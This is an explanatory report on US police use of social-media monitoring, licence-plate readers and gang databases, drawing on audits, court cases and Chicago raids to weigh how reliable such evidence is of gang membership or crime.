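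By 2016, 151 state and local agencies had subscribed to social-media monitoring services, according to a Brennan Center count. *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police* (Borradaile and Burkhardt, 2020) lists the vendors, including Dataminr, Geofeedia and DigitalStakeout. Borradaile, Burkhardt and a colleague also made a rare check of what one of these products collected. They asked ten agencies for records of DigitalStakeout use, and the police in Corvallis, a small university city in Oregon, sent logs of 7,240 posts from 13 months of automatic searches. The company had chosen the search terms, in three sets for narcotics, terrorism and general law enforcement.

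For the narcotics search, the researchers compared the tweets the software had flagged with other local tweets from the same period to work out which words had triggered it. "Broken" matched 178 tweets from an automated weather account forecasting broken clouds, and only six other tweets. "Hop" matched tweets about breweries, and "bowl" matched tweets about bowling and bowls of food. About a quarter of the keywords related to marijuana, which was legal in Oregon. The general law-enforcement search also collected posts from Washington State and Arkansas, apparently because places there have names similar to Benton County, where Corvallis is.

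The researchers found no statistically significant racial difference between the users the software flagged for narcotics or terrorism and other people who tweeted from Corvallis, although the samples were small. Black and Hispanic people seemed to be more common among the city's Twitter users than among its residents, so police could end up watching them more even if the software searched Twitter impartially. Corvallis police never opened the results of the automatic searches, so the software's mistakes led to no stops or arrests.

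The audit covered one small city and a simple keyword tool, and none of the searches was specifically for gangs. It is good evidence that a vendor can sell police a search that returns mostly useless results. A detective who follows particular accounts would probably do better, but has the harder task of judging whether people meant what they posted.

### What young people mean by their posts

Forrest Stuart, a Stanford sociologist, tried to answer that question by spending time with people who made such posts. He directed an after-school violence-prevention programme on Chicago's South Side, where he recruited 60 young men from five gang factions. Stanford News (2019) reported that he observed them directly for 20 to 50 hours a week over two years, so he could compare what they posted with what they did.

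One of the people Stuart studied, whom he calls Tevin, spent a week posting photos of himself holding a large pistol in his bedroom, bathroom and living room. To make people believe he was always armed, he had briefly borrowed the gun from a visiting cousin, taken every picture within minutes and changed clothes between shots. *Study*, a report by Chicago's public radio station WBEZ, quotes Stuart's conclusion that police, judges and probation officers have "massively overestimated" the link between what someone does online and offline.

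The photos were good evidence that Tevin had held a gun, which may have been illegal, but poor evidence that he still had one. An officer who searched his home because of them would probably have found no gun, and one who used them to judge how dangerous he was would have been misled by an image he had invented.

Stuart also found that rivals check one another's claims. They film a corner as they drive past to prove that the armed young men in a photo are not there. They dig up embarrassing pictures, as when someone reposted a four-year-old photo of a young man in an oversized tuxedo beside a recent one of him looking menacing. *Keeping it real* (2025), a study of Chicago Latino gangs, looks at similar exchanges in 2,849 Facebook posts and thousands of replies, and analyzes how claims of gang membership develop over time. A screenshot in a police file may include a boast without the replies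 that mock it.

The most dangerous tactic Stuart saw was "catching lacking", which means filming a rival while he does something ordinary, like studying or running errands with his family. These videos were among the least threatening to look at, but the victim may retaliate to save face, sometimes violently. In a later summary, Stuart (2024) wrote that virtually all hostile content stays online and that the posts most directly linked to violence are far more mundane than people imagine. If so, officers who search for guns and gang signs are looking at the wrong posts.

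His fieldwork has limits. Young men who attend a violence-prevention programme may be less violent than those who stay away, and they might play down their intentions to its director. A study of sixty people also cannot provide a rate for the whole city. But thousands of hours spent with these young men are much better evidence of why they post than a screenshot is.

Desmond Upton Patton, a Columbia University professor whose lab studies how violence starts on social media, told the programme *The Online Version of Us Versus Reality*, broadcast by WVTF (2019), that he was terrified by how easily people could misconstrue what others do online. Much of his research, however, concerns posts that do lead to violence.

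Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 Chicago users who suggested online that they had a connection with a gang or crew. Two trained social work students and two local experts, black and Latino people who worked with violence-prevention programmes, marked whether each tweet expressed aggression, loss or substance use. Aggression covered insults, threats, mentions of physical violence and plans for retaliation. Another reader broke ties between the students.

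At least one reader saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority agreed on only 185 of them, or 40 per cent. A majority agreed on 78 per cent of the tweets that anyone had marked for loss, and on 73 per cent of those marked for substance use. So careful readers disagreed most about aggression, which is what police care about most. The study did not include police officers. A gang detective with years in a neighbourhood might do better than a student, but an officer elsewhere who finds the same tweet in a file would have less context than these readers did.

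The team then trained software to recognise the three themes, so that outreach workers could find people who might need help. Combining text and images improved its average precision by 18 per cent over the better of the two alone. But software trained on human labels also learns the mistakes in them, and it can classify a tweet with high confidence even when the people who labelled it disagreed. The researchers did not release the tweets, partly because police could use them against the people who wrote them.

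### Do online disputes cause shootings?

The strongest argument for monitoring is that some posts get people killed. In June 2018, the Chicago Crime Commission, a civic group, published a new edition of its *Gang Book*, a guide for police in the region. The Associated Press reported from the commission's data that the biggest change in how gangs operated in ten years was their use of social media to goad enemies and hide drug deals. The same story quotes Rodney Phillips, who mediates gang conflicts in the Englewood neighbourhood, as saying that almost every flare-up of gang violence now has some online connection. Phillips based that estimate on his own experience, not the commission's data.

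The story's main example is Lamanta Reese, a 19-year-old who taunted rivals on YouTube. Someone made a crude comment online about the mother of Quinton Gates, a member of another faction of the same gang. Reese replied with a smiley face. Prosecutors charged Gates with shooting Reese 11 times, and the authorities said Gates might have taken the emoji as an insult. Phillips thought that without social media Reese might just have laughed, and the dispute would have ended there.

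Patton's research offers some support for the idea that online taunts can lead to violence. Several users in his team's study came from the Twitter network of Gakirah Barnes, a self-identified Chicago gang member who died in April 2014. The Trace (2017) described a pattern in her exchanges where she mourned a friend in public, rivals mocked the dead and others felt obliged to strike back. One rival responded to her grief by daring her to enter his territory. In *When Twitter Fingers Turn to Trigger Fingers*, 17 young black men with current or past gang involvement judged a set of tweets and found insults threatening, as well as direct threats. Chicago police also told WBEZ of several people who were shot after taunting rivals on live streams.

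Phillips hears about a shooting and then searches online for the quarrel behind it, while Stuart starts with the posts and watches what follows. Both could be right even though they seem to disagree, because most shootings could have a post behind them even if hardly any posts lead to a shooting.

Most hostile posts probably do not lead to a shooting. Stuart told WBEZ that gang-affiliated Chicagoans post hundreds of insults and threats every day. If they post 300 a day, that is about 110,000 a year. Chicago had a little over 4,000 shooting victims in 2016, according to Blandfort and colleagues. Even if a different hostile post had caused each of those shootings, only about 4 in 100 posts would have led to one. The true share must be much lower, since many shootings have other causes and a single quarrel can produce dozens of posts. On these figures, an officer who treated every hostile post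 as a sign of a coming shooting would be wrong at least 96 times in 100.

Officers can still make good use of posts, depending on what they want to know. To prevent a retaliation, they need to know how rivals will take a post, whatever its author meant. Reese's emoji could have been a useful warning that he was in danger, although it gave no sign that he was a threat to others. Extra patrols near a likely target do little harm if the warning proves false. But an arrest or a refusal of bail depends on what the author meant and did, and a mistake can keep someone in jail for months, as it did Jamal.

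Mediators use posts in the first way. Phillips searches YouTube and Facebook before he goes out to the streets to learn whom he should talk to. When Corey Brooks, a pastor in the Englewood area, negotiated a truce between factions of two rival Chicago gangs in 2016, he insisted that they stop posting taunts. The truce held for 18 months, longer than most, but one case can't show that the ban on taunts was the reason.

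## When do a person's movements lead to a stop or an arrest?

Police can become suspicious of people because of where they go as well as what they post. Officers have long treated regular presence in a gang's territory as a sign of membership. More recently, police have used licence-plate readers, and software that picks out unusual journeys, to choose which drivers to stop. The best-documented programme of this kind is the US Border Patrol's, which was built to catch smugglers and people crossing the border illegally, not gang members. It shows how travel data can lead to a detention, but it is not evidence of gang arrests.

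### Being seen in gang territory

An officer who talks to some young men outside a block of flats may write down their names, the time and the address. If police associate the address with a gang, the note becomes a record that they were all in gang territory. Until the NYPD changed its criteria in 2023, enough notes like this could help put someone in its gang database.

Seeing someone on a crew's estate does little to show whether they are a member or a neighbour. If 40 crew members and 2,000 other people live there, nearly all of them cross the courtyard every day. A department that sends more patrols to the estate will record more sightings of its residents, even if they go out no more than before. Presence is better evidence about a visitor. An officer who repeatedly sees a young man from across the city standing with a crew on its corner has some evidence that he belongs to it, although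 he may be there to visit a relative.

In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court ruled that being in a high-crime area does not by itself give an officer reasonable suspicion. Officers can still consider the area along with the person's behaviour, and in that case the man had run away when he saw the police.

Under a 1992 Chicago ordinance, an officer who saw a suspected gang member standing around with anyone else "with no apparent purpose" had to order the whole group to leave. The officer could arrest anyone who stayed, including people not suspected of gang membership. Police gave more than 89,000 of these orders in three years and arrested more than 42,000 people. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999) because it was too vague.

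### How a route becomes a traffic stop

The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) found that the Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country. Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents.

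Licence plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each plate to text and attach a location. Police commonly use them to look for particular vehicles, such as stolen cars. The Border Patrol also uses them to find drivers it was not already looking for. About a decade ago, it began working with other agencies in Southern California on recognizing patterns in the data. Its algorithm now flags vehicles by their starting point, destination and route, and agents can then examine them.

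The agency chose its own criteria for what is suspicious, including short trips to the border region, driving on backcountry roads and using a rental car. Analysts also look for drivers who seem to be avoiding official checkpoints. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, so outsiders cannot check how many ordinary journeys fit those definitions.

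Some of the cameras are far from the border. The reporters found at least four in the Phoenix area, one more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others around Detroit. Workers had hidden many of the cameras in traffic barrels. The Border Patrol can also search a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 licence-plate readers in 22 states through the private company Flock Safety. Flock said it had paused its pilot programmes with the agency.

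Agents who want someone stopped may ask local police to do it. A local officer then looks for a traffic violation, such as speeding, a missed signal or an air freshener that blocks the view. Texas deputies and Border Patrol agents traded tips in a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway. Joel Babb, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy in the group, said of the Texas traffic code that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

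Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the tip. Babb testified that he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without revealing much about it. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than disclose details of its cameras. A driver who does not know about the tip can challenge the traffic violation but not why officers were interested in the car.

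A federal grant programme called Operation Stonegarden pays for local plate readers and for overtime that local officers spend on Border Patrol priorities. It gave out $342 million over four years, and Congress allocated $450 million for the next four.

### What happened to the drivers

Alek Schott sells products to pipeline companies for his father's business in Houston. In March 2022 he drove to Carrizo Springs, in the Texas oil country, and met a customer. Federal agents knew his route, that he had slept in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, and that he had met a female colleague there in the morning. At the Border Patrol's request, Babb stopped him near San Antonio on his way home for drifting out of his lane.

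The Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*, written by Schott's lawyers, describes the rest of the stop. Babb asked him about drugs and cash, and Schott refused to let him search the truck. Babb called for a drug dog, which jumped up at the truck just after its handler gestured. Three officers then searched for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb told Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had not drifted.

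In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck from South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville, carrying packages that immigrant families were sending to Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up several thousand dollars in cash but no contraband. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organized criminal activity. His employer said the cash came from customers who were used to paying that way. Prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck, but the employer spent about $20,000 on legal fees to clear him and recover the trailer.

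*Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, describes a similar stop in which officers may have used a different system. Grace Knowles, from Virginia, was on a road trip in September 2025 when an officer pulled her over for staying too long in the left lane. He said he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He suspected she was lying about having been in New Orleans because the camera data on his screen showed no record of her car there, and he relaxed when she produced a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. The story rests on Knowles's account alone, and Stanley says only that the Border Patrol may have been involved.

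These cases cannot show how often the programme makes mistakes. Reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear from drivers who did nothing wrong and were angry enough to complain. But many mistakes also stay hidden, because an innocent driver whom an officer lets go after a few questions may never learn that a camera was involved.

### Why an unusual route is weak evidence

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the reporters that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said that a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution govern their use, and that the Border Patrol may legally operate anywhere in the country. It declined to describe operations, citing national security. One former official compared the software to the way agents had always worked, developing hunches about smugglers' routes and then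 finding a legal reason to stop the car.

The best argument for the programme would be that it finds smugglers, but accounts of how often it does so conflict. A former agent in California said that once he had learned to recognise suspicious patterns, 85 per cent of his stops turned up contraband. A former official from another sector said he knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. Babb's remark to Schott suggests a success rate nearer 10 per cent, although he was talking about his unit's searches in general and may have been trying to calm an annoyed driver.

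These figures could all be accurate, because the success rate depends heavily on how many drivers on a road are smugglers. In an invented example, 100,000 drivers make a quick trip to a border town and back in one month, and 100 of them are smuggling. The software flags 80 per cent of the smugglers and only 2 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 80 smugglers and 1,998 innocent drivers. An officer who stopped every flagged driver would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time, even though the software is 40 times more likely to flag a smuggler than an innocent driver. For the same software to reach the Californian agent's 85 per cent, about one driver in eight would have to be a smuggler. His own observations of the cars may also explain much of his success rate.

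The software needs other evidence to do well because unusual routes have many ordinary explanations. People who sell to oil companies drive to oilfields, and couriers who serve Mexican families drive to Mexico. Some police treat even normal journeys as suspicious. A federal judge wrote that the Kansas Highway Patrol trained troopers to suspect anyone on an interstate because these roads are supposedly "drug corridors", according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says State Troopers’ ‘Kansas Two Step’ Bullshit Violates The Rights*. Every driver there is on an interstate, so that fact gives an officer no evidence about any one of them.

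### Congress and the courts

Democrats in Congress objected within days of the investigation. On 24 November 2025, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the agency, telling it to stop using plate readers and predictive algorithms (Markey, 2025). He also asked whether it had tested their accuracy, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and how many had proved mistaken. Anyone judging the 85 per cent claim would need those figures. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program*, also reported objections from Senator Mark Warner and from Representative Dan Goldman, who wrote that "driving isn't probable cause".

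The programme appears to have grown since then. In September 2026, *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) reported that Border Patrol units also analyzed financial data and had local police stop people whom the units did not suspect of any particular crime. The agency calls these units Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a spokesperson described their work as "intelligence-informed analysis". In *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, the privacy group EPIC responded by urging lawmakers to act.

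Schott won his lawsuit on 28 September 2026, when a federal jury found Bexar County liable for systematically violating the Fourth Amendment rights of thousands of drivers (Reason, *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver*, 2026). The Border Patrol was not a defendant. The verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom (Putman, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, 2026). The Supreme Court lets police stop a driver for a real violation even when they want to investigate something else, so the verdict would do little for someone in Gutierrez Lugo's position if he really was speeding.

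Judges disagree about whether searching plate-reader records requires a warrant. In January 2026 a federal court in Virginia upheld Norfolk's use of Flock cameras, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026), a notice from the city's lawyers. The Institute for Justice (2026) noted that the cameras had recorded one plaintiff's location 475 times in four months. Other courts had reached similar conclusions about fixed cameras. In the autumn, however, a judge in an Oklahoma case threw out evidence because a deputy had searched plate-reader records without a warrant. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported that the deputy had started following a rental car only because it had California plates.

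### Location records in gang cases

The evidence that police arrest alleged gang members over unusual journeys is weak. Officers stopped Schott, Gutierrez Lugo and Knowles to look for drugs, cash or smuggled people. Gutierrez Lugo's arrest is the closest to a gang case, because he was arrested for engaging in organized criminal activity, a Texas offence that covers street gangs as well as other criminal groups. However, the Associated Press account mentions no gang. There may be gang cases that nobody outside the police knows about, because officers in whisper stops leave the tip out of their reports.

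Prosecutors of criminal groups use location records to place a suspect near a particular crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government had obtained 127 days of phone-location records for a man accused of robbing phone shops with a crew, and the records put his phone near four of the robberies. A phone's location near a robbery is much better evidence than an odd route, because it concerns a specific offence at a specific time. The Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for such records.

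Police can misread location records. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Hugo Parra's arrest in San Diego for attempted carjacking. Police had relied on a witness and a Flock alert for a car that roughly matched the one Parra was riding in. The lawsuit alleges that police should have known from the alert's timestamp that it was the wrong car.

Plate readers could affect gang policing more directly by producing association data. Stanley reports that Flock has advertised software that finds vehicles often seen together. In *Was it a coincidental traffic stop or AI powered surveillance* (2026), Flock told Reason that it does not engage in predictive policing and that its alerts concern vehicles linked to crimes or missing people. However, finding cars that travel together does not require a forecast. Two gang members driving to meet a rival would produce the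 same record as two neighbours who commute to the same factory at the same time, and a detective who already had a gang file on one of the drivers might add the other to it.

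## What happened in Chicago in 2017?

Chicago recorded 650 homicides in 2017, and police said that most had a gang connection, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2018). Police responded with raids on drug dealers and a ten-month undercover operation on Facebook. Federal immigration agents used the city's gang labels to choose people to arrest. The evidence differed across these events, from guns that officers had bought from suspects online to little more than an old note that a suspect belonged to a gang.

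Any Chicago officer, including one posted in a school, could label someone a gang member, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2018) that the MacArthur Justice Center filed for community groups and four men who disputed their labels. Officers filled in one kind of card after an arrest and another after a street stop. They could base the label on an admission, a tattoo, a hand sign, or the word of another officer or a reliable informant. The complaint says police also used posts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and labelled more than 15,000 adults in 2017 alone. It accuses officers of "block-labelling", or assigning people to whichever gang police had mapped to the block where officers met them.

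### Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez

On 27 March 2017, agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, arrested Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez at his home on Chicago's Southwest Side. He was an undocumented immigrant, a mechanic and a father of three. Ten weeks earlier, someone had shot him from a passing car, leaving him with a brain injury and partial paralysis.

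In his *Complaint* (2017), filed in federal court on 1 May, Catalan-Ramirez alleged that six agents entered his home without a warrant or consent. He said he asked them to handcuff him in front because of his injuries, but they pinned him to the floor. He also said a hospital doctor diagnosed a fractured shoulder afterwards. According to the complaint, on the day of his arrest, agents raiding another home in search of a young US citizen shot the young man's father. Catalan-Ramirez later dropped his case, so no court decided whether his account of the arrest was true.

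The agents apparently came for him because of a gang label. According to the complaint, a deportation officer confirmed that Chicago police had told ICE he was affiliated with a gang, and that ICE had targeted him in its gang operations. Chicago calls itself a sanctuary city, and its ordinance generally bars police from telling federal agents about a person's immigration status. But according to the complaint, it did not bar them from sharing a gang label along with the person's other details.

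It is unclear what evidence police had for the label. His lawyers believed that police had created it in 2014 or 2015, and said that no one had told him about it. The class action complaint states that police had listed him as a member of two rival gangs because of where they had encountered him. He is unlikely to have belonged to both, and a system that allowed both entries was not checking them against each other.

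ICE would not comment on the lawsuit, but its spokeswoman told The Marshall Project that local police provide "actionable intelligence" on gangs (*How ICE Uses Secret Police Databases to Arrest Immigrants*). In May 2017, ICE announced that a national operation had led to the arrest of 1,095 "confirmed" gang members and affiliates. It counted people as confirmed if they admitted membership or met other criteria, such as a "reliable source" identifying them. If ICE treats a police department as a reliable source, an unverified police label can count as confirmation. In July, ICE arrested another 650 people in raids focused on alleged teenage gang members. Only 130 of the 650 had criminal convictions.

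Chicago settled with Catalan-Ramirez in December 2017. The police agreed to tell federal immigration officials in a letter that they could not verify he was a gang member, and the letter went into the gang database, according to the MacArthur Justice Center, which represented him. Injustice Watch reported that the department said it did not object to his application for a U visa, which is for crime victims. ICE released him in January 2018, after about ten months in detention. WTXL reported that ICE agreed to stay his deportation, and that he dropped his remaining claims so he could be with his children.

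His lawyers described the settlement in stronger terms than the police did. Neves (2017), in *Man Whose False Inclusion in CPD Gang Database Made him ICE Target*, announced that the city would change his records to make clear that he "is not a gang member". The police had conceded only that they could not verify that he was one. Their admission does not prove he was never in a gang, but it is damaging, because ICE had detained him for months after receiving a gang label the police could not support. The settlement is not a court finding. According to *Plaintiff's Rule 41(a)(1) Notice of Dismissal with Prejudice*, the two sides agreed to end the lawsuit before the city had answered it.

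### Luis Vicente Pedrote-Salinas

Luis Vicente Pedrote-Salinas sued Chicago police in July 2017 for labeling him a gang member six years earlier. In January 2011, when he was 19, two officers on a "gang suppression mission" found him in his parked car with an unopened can of beer in the cup holder. They arrested him for possessing alcohol as a minor, a charge that did not stand. They also wrote in their report that he had admitted to being a member of the Latin Kings.

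Pedrote-Salinas denied saying so. In the MacArthur Justice Center's *Complaint* (2017), he alleged that the officers invented the admission because he was a young Latino man in an area they considered Latin Kings territory. Two other men in the later class action said the same about their own arrest reports. Without a recording, a court would have to choose between the officers' word and his.

That August, agents from ICE's investigative branch raided his family's home at one in the morning. They were looking for members of the Maniac Latin Disciples, the Latin Kings' rivals, but had also reviewed Chicago police files that linked him to the Latin Kings. They reported that he admitted associating with the gang's members. He said he had admitted only to being in contact with a cousin, and he believed the agents suspected that cousin of being a member. If he was right, they counted contact with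 a relative as a second admission.

His lawyers argued that the agents should have known he was not a Latin King because he lived in the Disciples' territory. This is some evidence in his favor, but it relies on the same assumption he objected to when police made it, that a young man's address shows which gang he belongs to.

ICE held Pedrote-Salinas for about six months. He had come from Mexico at the age of five and had no convictions. In 2015, the immigration service refused him Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protects some people from deportation if they came to the United States as children. The service said only that he had not shown he deserved a favourable decision. In 2016, Chicago police refused to certify him for a U visa after a man with a pistol robbed the Subway sandwich shop where he was working. They considered the restaurant the victim and him a witness.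 He believed that the gang label was behind both refusals, but neither agency gave it as a reason.

Judge Joan Lefkow of the federal district court in Chicago dismissed *Pedrote-Salinas v. Johnson et al* on 22 May 2018. In ruling on the dismissal, she had to assume that the facts in Pedrote-Salinas's complaint were true, so she did not decide whether he had been in the gang or whether the officers had lied. She considered whether, on his account, the police had violated his constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property.

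Under the test Lefkow applied, the plaintiff had to show that the government had publicly damaged his reputation and that he had lost a legal right or status as a result. She readily accepted that a gang label harms a person's reputation and that sharing it with immigration officials made it public enough. But she found that he had lost no right. He was in the country without legal status, and his complaint did not allege that the agents lacked a legal basis to arrest him. He had also been free to apply for deferred action and a visa, which officials may refuse at their discretion.

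The ruling shows why a false gang label is hard to challenge in court. Lefkow looked at whether the agents had a lawful ground for the arrest, and Pedrote-Salinas's immigration status gave them one, even though he may well have been right that ICE would never have come to his door without the label.

Lefkow was also the judge in Catalan-Ramirez's case. She might have allowed his claim to continue because, unlike Pedrote-Salinas, he alleged that agents had entered his home unlawfully and arrested him without probable cause. But the settlement gave him a corrected record and support for his visa, neither of which Pedrote-Salinas got from his lawsuit.

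Pedrote-Salinas was due to leave the country on 20 July 2017, but he was still living in Chicago the following year. He joined the class action in June 2018, four weeks after the dismissal. He alleged in that case that two officers had searched his car without his consent in February 2018, after running his number plate and seeing the gang label.

### Arrests in May and June 2017

Two other plaintiffs in the class action said their gang labels had affected how police treated them in 2017. Jonathan Warner was 19 when officers arrested him in 2015 on suspicion of stealing a bottle of cologne from a Sears. He had gone inside to wait for a bus and said he never left with the bottle. The officers recorded him as a self-admitted member of the Four Corner Hustlers. Warner denied this too, and alleged that they labelled him because he lived in what police considered the gang's territory.

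On 3 May 2017, Warner was walking to collect his younger brother from school when an officer in an unmarked car called out to him. Warner kept walking. According to the complaint, the officer got out and grabbed his arm, let go after Warner started filming, and then followed and arrested him. The officer reported that Warner had been shouting "weed" and blocking traffic, charged him with soliciting unlawful business under a city ordinance, and noted his gang in the arrest report.

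Warner spent two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in November, on the day the trial was due to start. His lawyers believed the officer arrested him because of the label. The arrest report shows that the officer linked Warner to the gang, but not that he arrested him for that reason. The officer might have been reacting to Warner walking away and filming him, or Warner might have been selling cannabis. There is clearer evidence that the label affected what happened after the arrest. According to the complaint, a prosecutor asked a judge to ban Warner from the area around his own home because of his gang status, and the judge refused.

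Lester Cooper's case is better evidence that a gang label can keep someone in custody. On 18 June 2017, after a minor car accident, police arrested him for driving with a suspended licence, driving without insurance and two other traffic violations. Drivers arrested for such offences commonly leave the police station on an I-bond, a promise to appear in court that requires no upfront payment. But the complaint cites a Chicago police directive that requires district commanders to ensure that "verified" gang members charged with jailable offences do not receive one.

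Officers arrested Cooper over the accident and sent him to jail, and two days later a judge put him under house arrest with an electronic monitor. Cooper said that on 30 June a surprised traffic judge looked up his case, told him the gang label was the reason, and released him from house arrest. The traffic charges were gone by October. The account is Cooper's own, and the complaint names two different factions of the Vice Lords as the gang on his record. But unlike Warner, he could point to a written rule that made the label matter.

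The youngest arrestee in these filings, Tomas Gaete, was 17 when police wrongly accused him of a gang-related shooting. He spent a week in jail before the case collapsed. The complaint alleges that officers had labelled him because of his race and where he went to high school, but not that the label led them to suspect him. It doesn't date the arrest, but his age places it between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

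None of these arrests is known to have been based on a combination of social-media posts, contacts and travel. According to the filings, the gang labels came from disputed admissions and from neighbourhoods. The filings mention posts only as something Chicago police generally used, and contacts in only one case, through Pedrote-Salinas's cousin. None of the men alleged that police had tracked his journeys. Chicago police may have made arrests based on all three that year that no filing describes.

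### Gang raids and the Strategic Subject List

Chicago police often announced how many of the people they had arrested in a raid were on the Strategic Subject List, their risk ranking for gun violence. The largest such raid was in May 2016, when 117 of the 140 people arrested were on the list, according to NBC Chicago. The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Conducts Another Successful Gang Raid Heading into the Holiday Weekend* (2016) reported that 76 of the 88 people arrested in another raid were on it. That release is dated 2 July 2016, so the raid did not happen in 2017.

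Police gave similar figures in the Chicago Police Department's *CPD Arrests Seventy-Four in Gang Enforcement Missions* (2016) and for raids covered by Fox 32 Chicago in *South Side crime raids net 68 people in massive sweep* and by DNAinfo (2016).

| Raid in 2016 | Arrests | On the list | What police said about the raid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 74 | 60 | Chose areas by past crime, drug sales, vice complaints and gang activity | Chicago Police Department |
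| April | 68 | 68 | Meant to reduce gun violence on the South Side | Fox 32 Chicago |
| May | 140 | 117 | Used the list in the operation | NBC Chicago |
| Late June | 27 | 27 | Struck three gangs linked to recent violence | Chicago Police Department |
| 1 July | 88 | 76 | Targeted violent gangs before the holiday weekend | Chicago Police Department |
| September | 77 | 63 | Followed complaints from residents and aldermen, and past crime | DNAinfo |

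Overall, 411 of the 474 people arrested, or 87 per cent, were on the Strategic Subject List. This does not show that the list identified the right people, because the percentage would be just as high for a list with no predictive value if officers used it to choose whom to arrest. If a clerk picked 1,300 names at random from everyone in the city with a past drug arrest, and officers then arrested 100 of those people, all 100 would be on the clerk's list. In April and June, everyone arrested was on the Strategic Subject List, as one would expect if police had chosen their targets from it.

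The share of arrested people who were on the list could be high even in raids where officers never looked at it. Police said in February 2016 that the score used a person's previous contact with police, known affiliations with gang members, and location. They chose that month's raid areas partly by past crime and gang activity. People who sell drugs on a corner that police have watched for years are likely to have police records, and those records put them on the list. Officers who raided that corner would arrest many listed people whether or not the score could forecast a shooting.

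The arrests also did not measure what the list was meant to predict. Police described the score as a person's likelihood of becoming a victim of gun violence, but most of the raids targeted drug sales, and all 27 people arrested in late June faced felony drug charges. An arrest for selling heroin neither confirms nor refutes a forecast that someone will be shot. To test the list, researchers would have to take the names on a given date, count how many of those people were later involved in shootings, and compare them with similar people not on the list. Police would also have to treat both groups alike in the meantime, because arresting people on the list could change the result.

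Austin Weekly News (2016) reported that the list included roughly 1,300 of the people most likely to commit violent crimes. Being on it was unusual if police counted only those people, but it would be weaker evidence about anyone they arrested if police also counted people with much lower scores. Police gave the number of people on the list, but not their scores.

Being on the list also did not mean that someone was a known gang member. In the February 2016 raids, police counted 60 people on the list but only 32 "documented gang members", so at least 28 of the 60 were not documented as members. In May, police counted 117 people on the list and 95 documented members. Austin Weekly News nevertheless described the people on the list who were arrested in May as more than 115 of the most dangerous gang members, treating a risk score as a gang label.

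Police chose targets for the 2017 raids in a more traditional way. In February, they arrested 81 people from a list of 122 repeat offenders that officers had spent three weeks compiling (Demarest, 2017, *81 Arrested In South, West Side Raids*). Of those arrested, 62 were convicted felons and 14 were on parole for selling drugs. Police superintendent Eddie Johnson said, "They're not new to us." Before the 4 July holiday, the organized crime unit asked each police district for a "top 10" list. DNAinfo (2017) reported that police then carried out 24 search warrants and arrested 58 people.

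These lists show that police knew the people they arrested, which does not require a forecast. But the raids produced stronger evidence than a gang label. A judge must find probable cause before issuing a search warrant, and in the July raids police found heroin or crack cocaine, cannabis and seven guns. CBS News reported that 55 of the 58 people arrested in those raids faced felony charges. A list may have led officers to a particular address, but prosecutors could rely on what police found there.

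### The Facebook operation

In December 2017, Chicago police announced that they had arrested 50 people and had warrants for another 18 after infiltrating secret Facebook groups. A confidential informant had told them in February about guns and drugs for sale in the groups, which users could see only if an administrator let them in. Officers created false identities, got invited and contacted sellers to arrange purchases. ABC7 Chicago's *50 arrested after Chicago police infiltrate Facebook groups selling guns, drugs* reported that officers bought 18 illegal guns, some with their serial numbers scratched off, and $45,000 worth of drugs.

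Superintendent Johnson complained that Facebook had not helped. The company replied that it had only just learned of the investigation and did not allow sales of guns or drugs. According to RTÉ's *Chicago police say Facebook 'secret groups' traffic in guns and drugs*, the two then agreed to work together. One Facebook group had advertised a "Thanksgiving special" on cocaine, cutting the price from $60 to $40. Among others, police arrested a primary school teacher at his school with scales of a kind often used to weigh drugs.

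The operation relied on social media as heavily as any gang case, but its evidence was much stronger. An officer who buys a gun has the gun, the messages that arranged the sale and usually a witness to the handover. The seller can still argue that police have the wrong person or pressured him into the sale, and a court can examine those claims. A court has far less to examine when the evidence is a friendship or a "like", neither of which is a crime.

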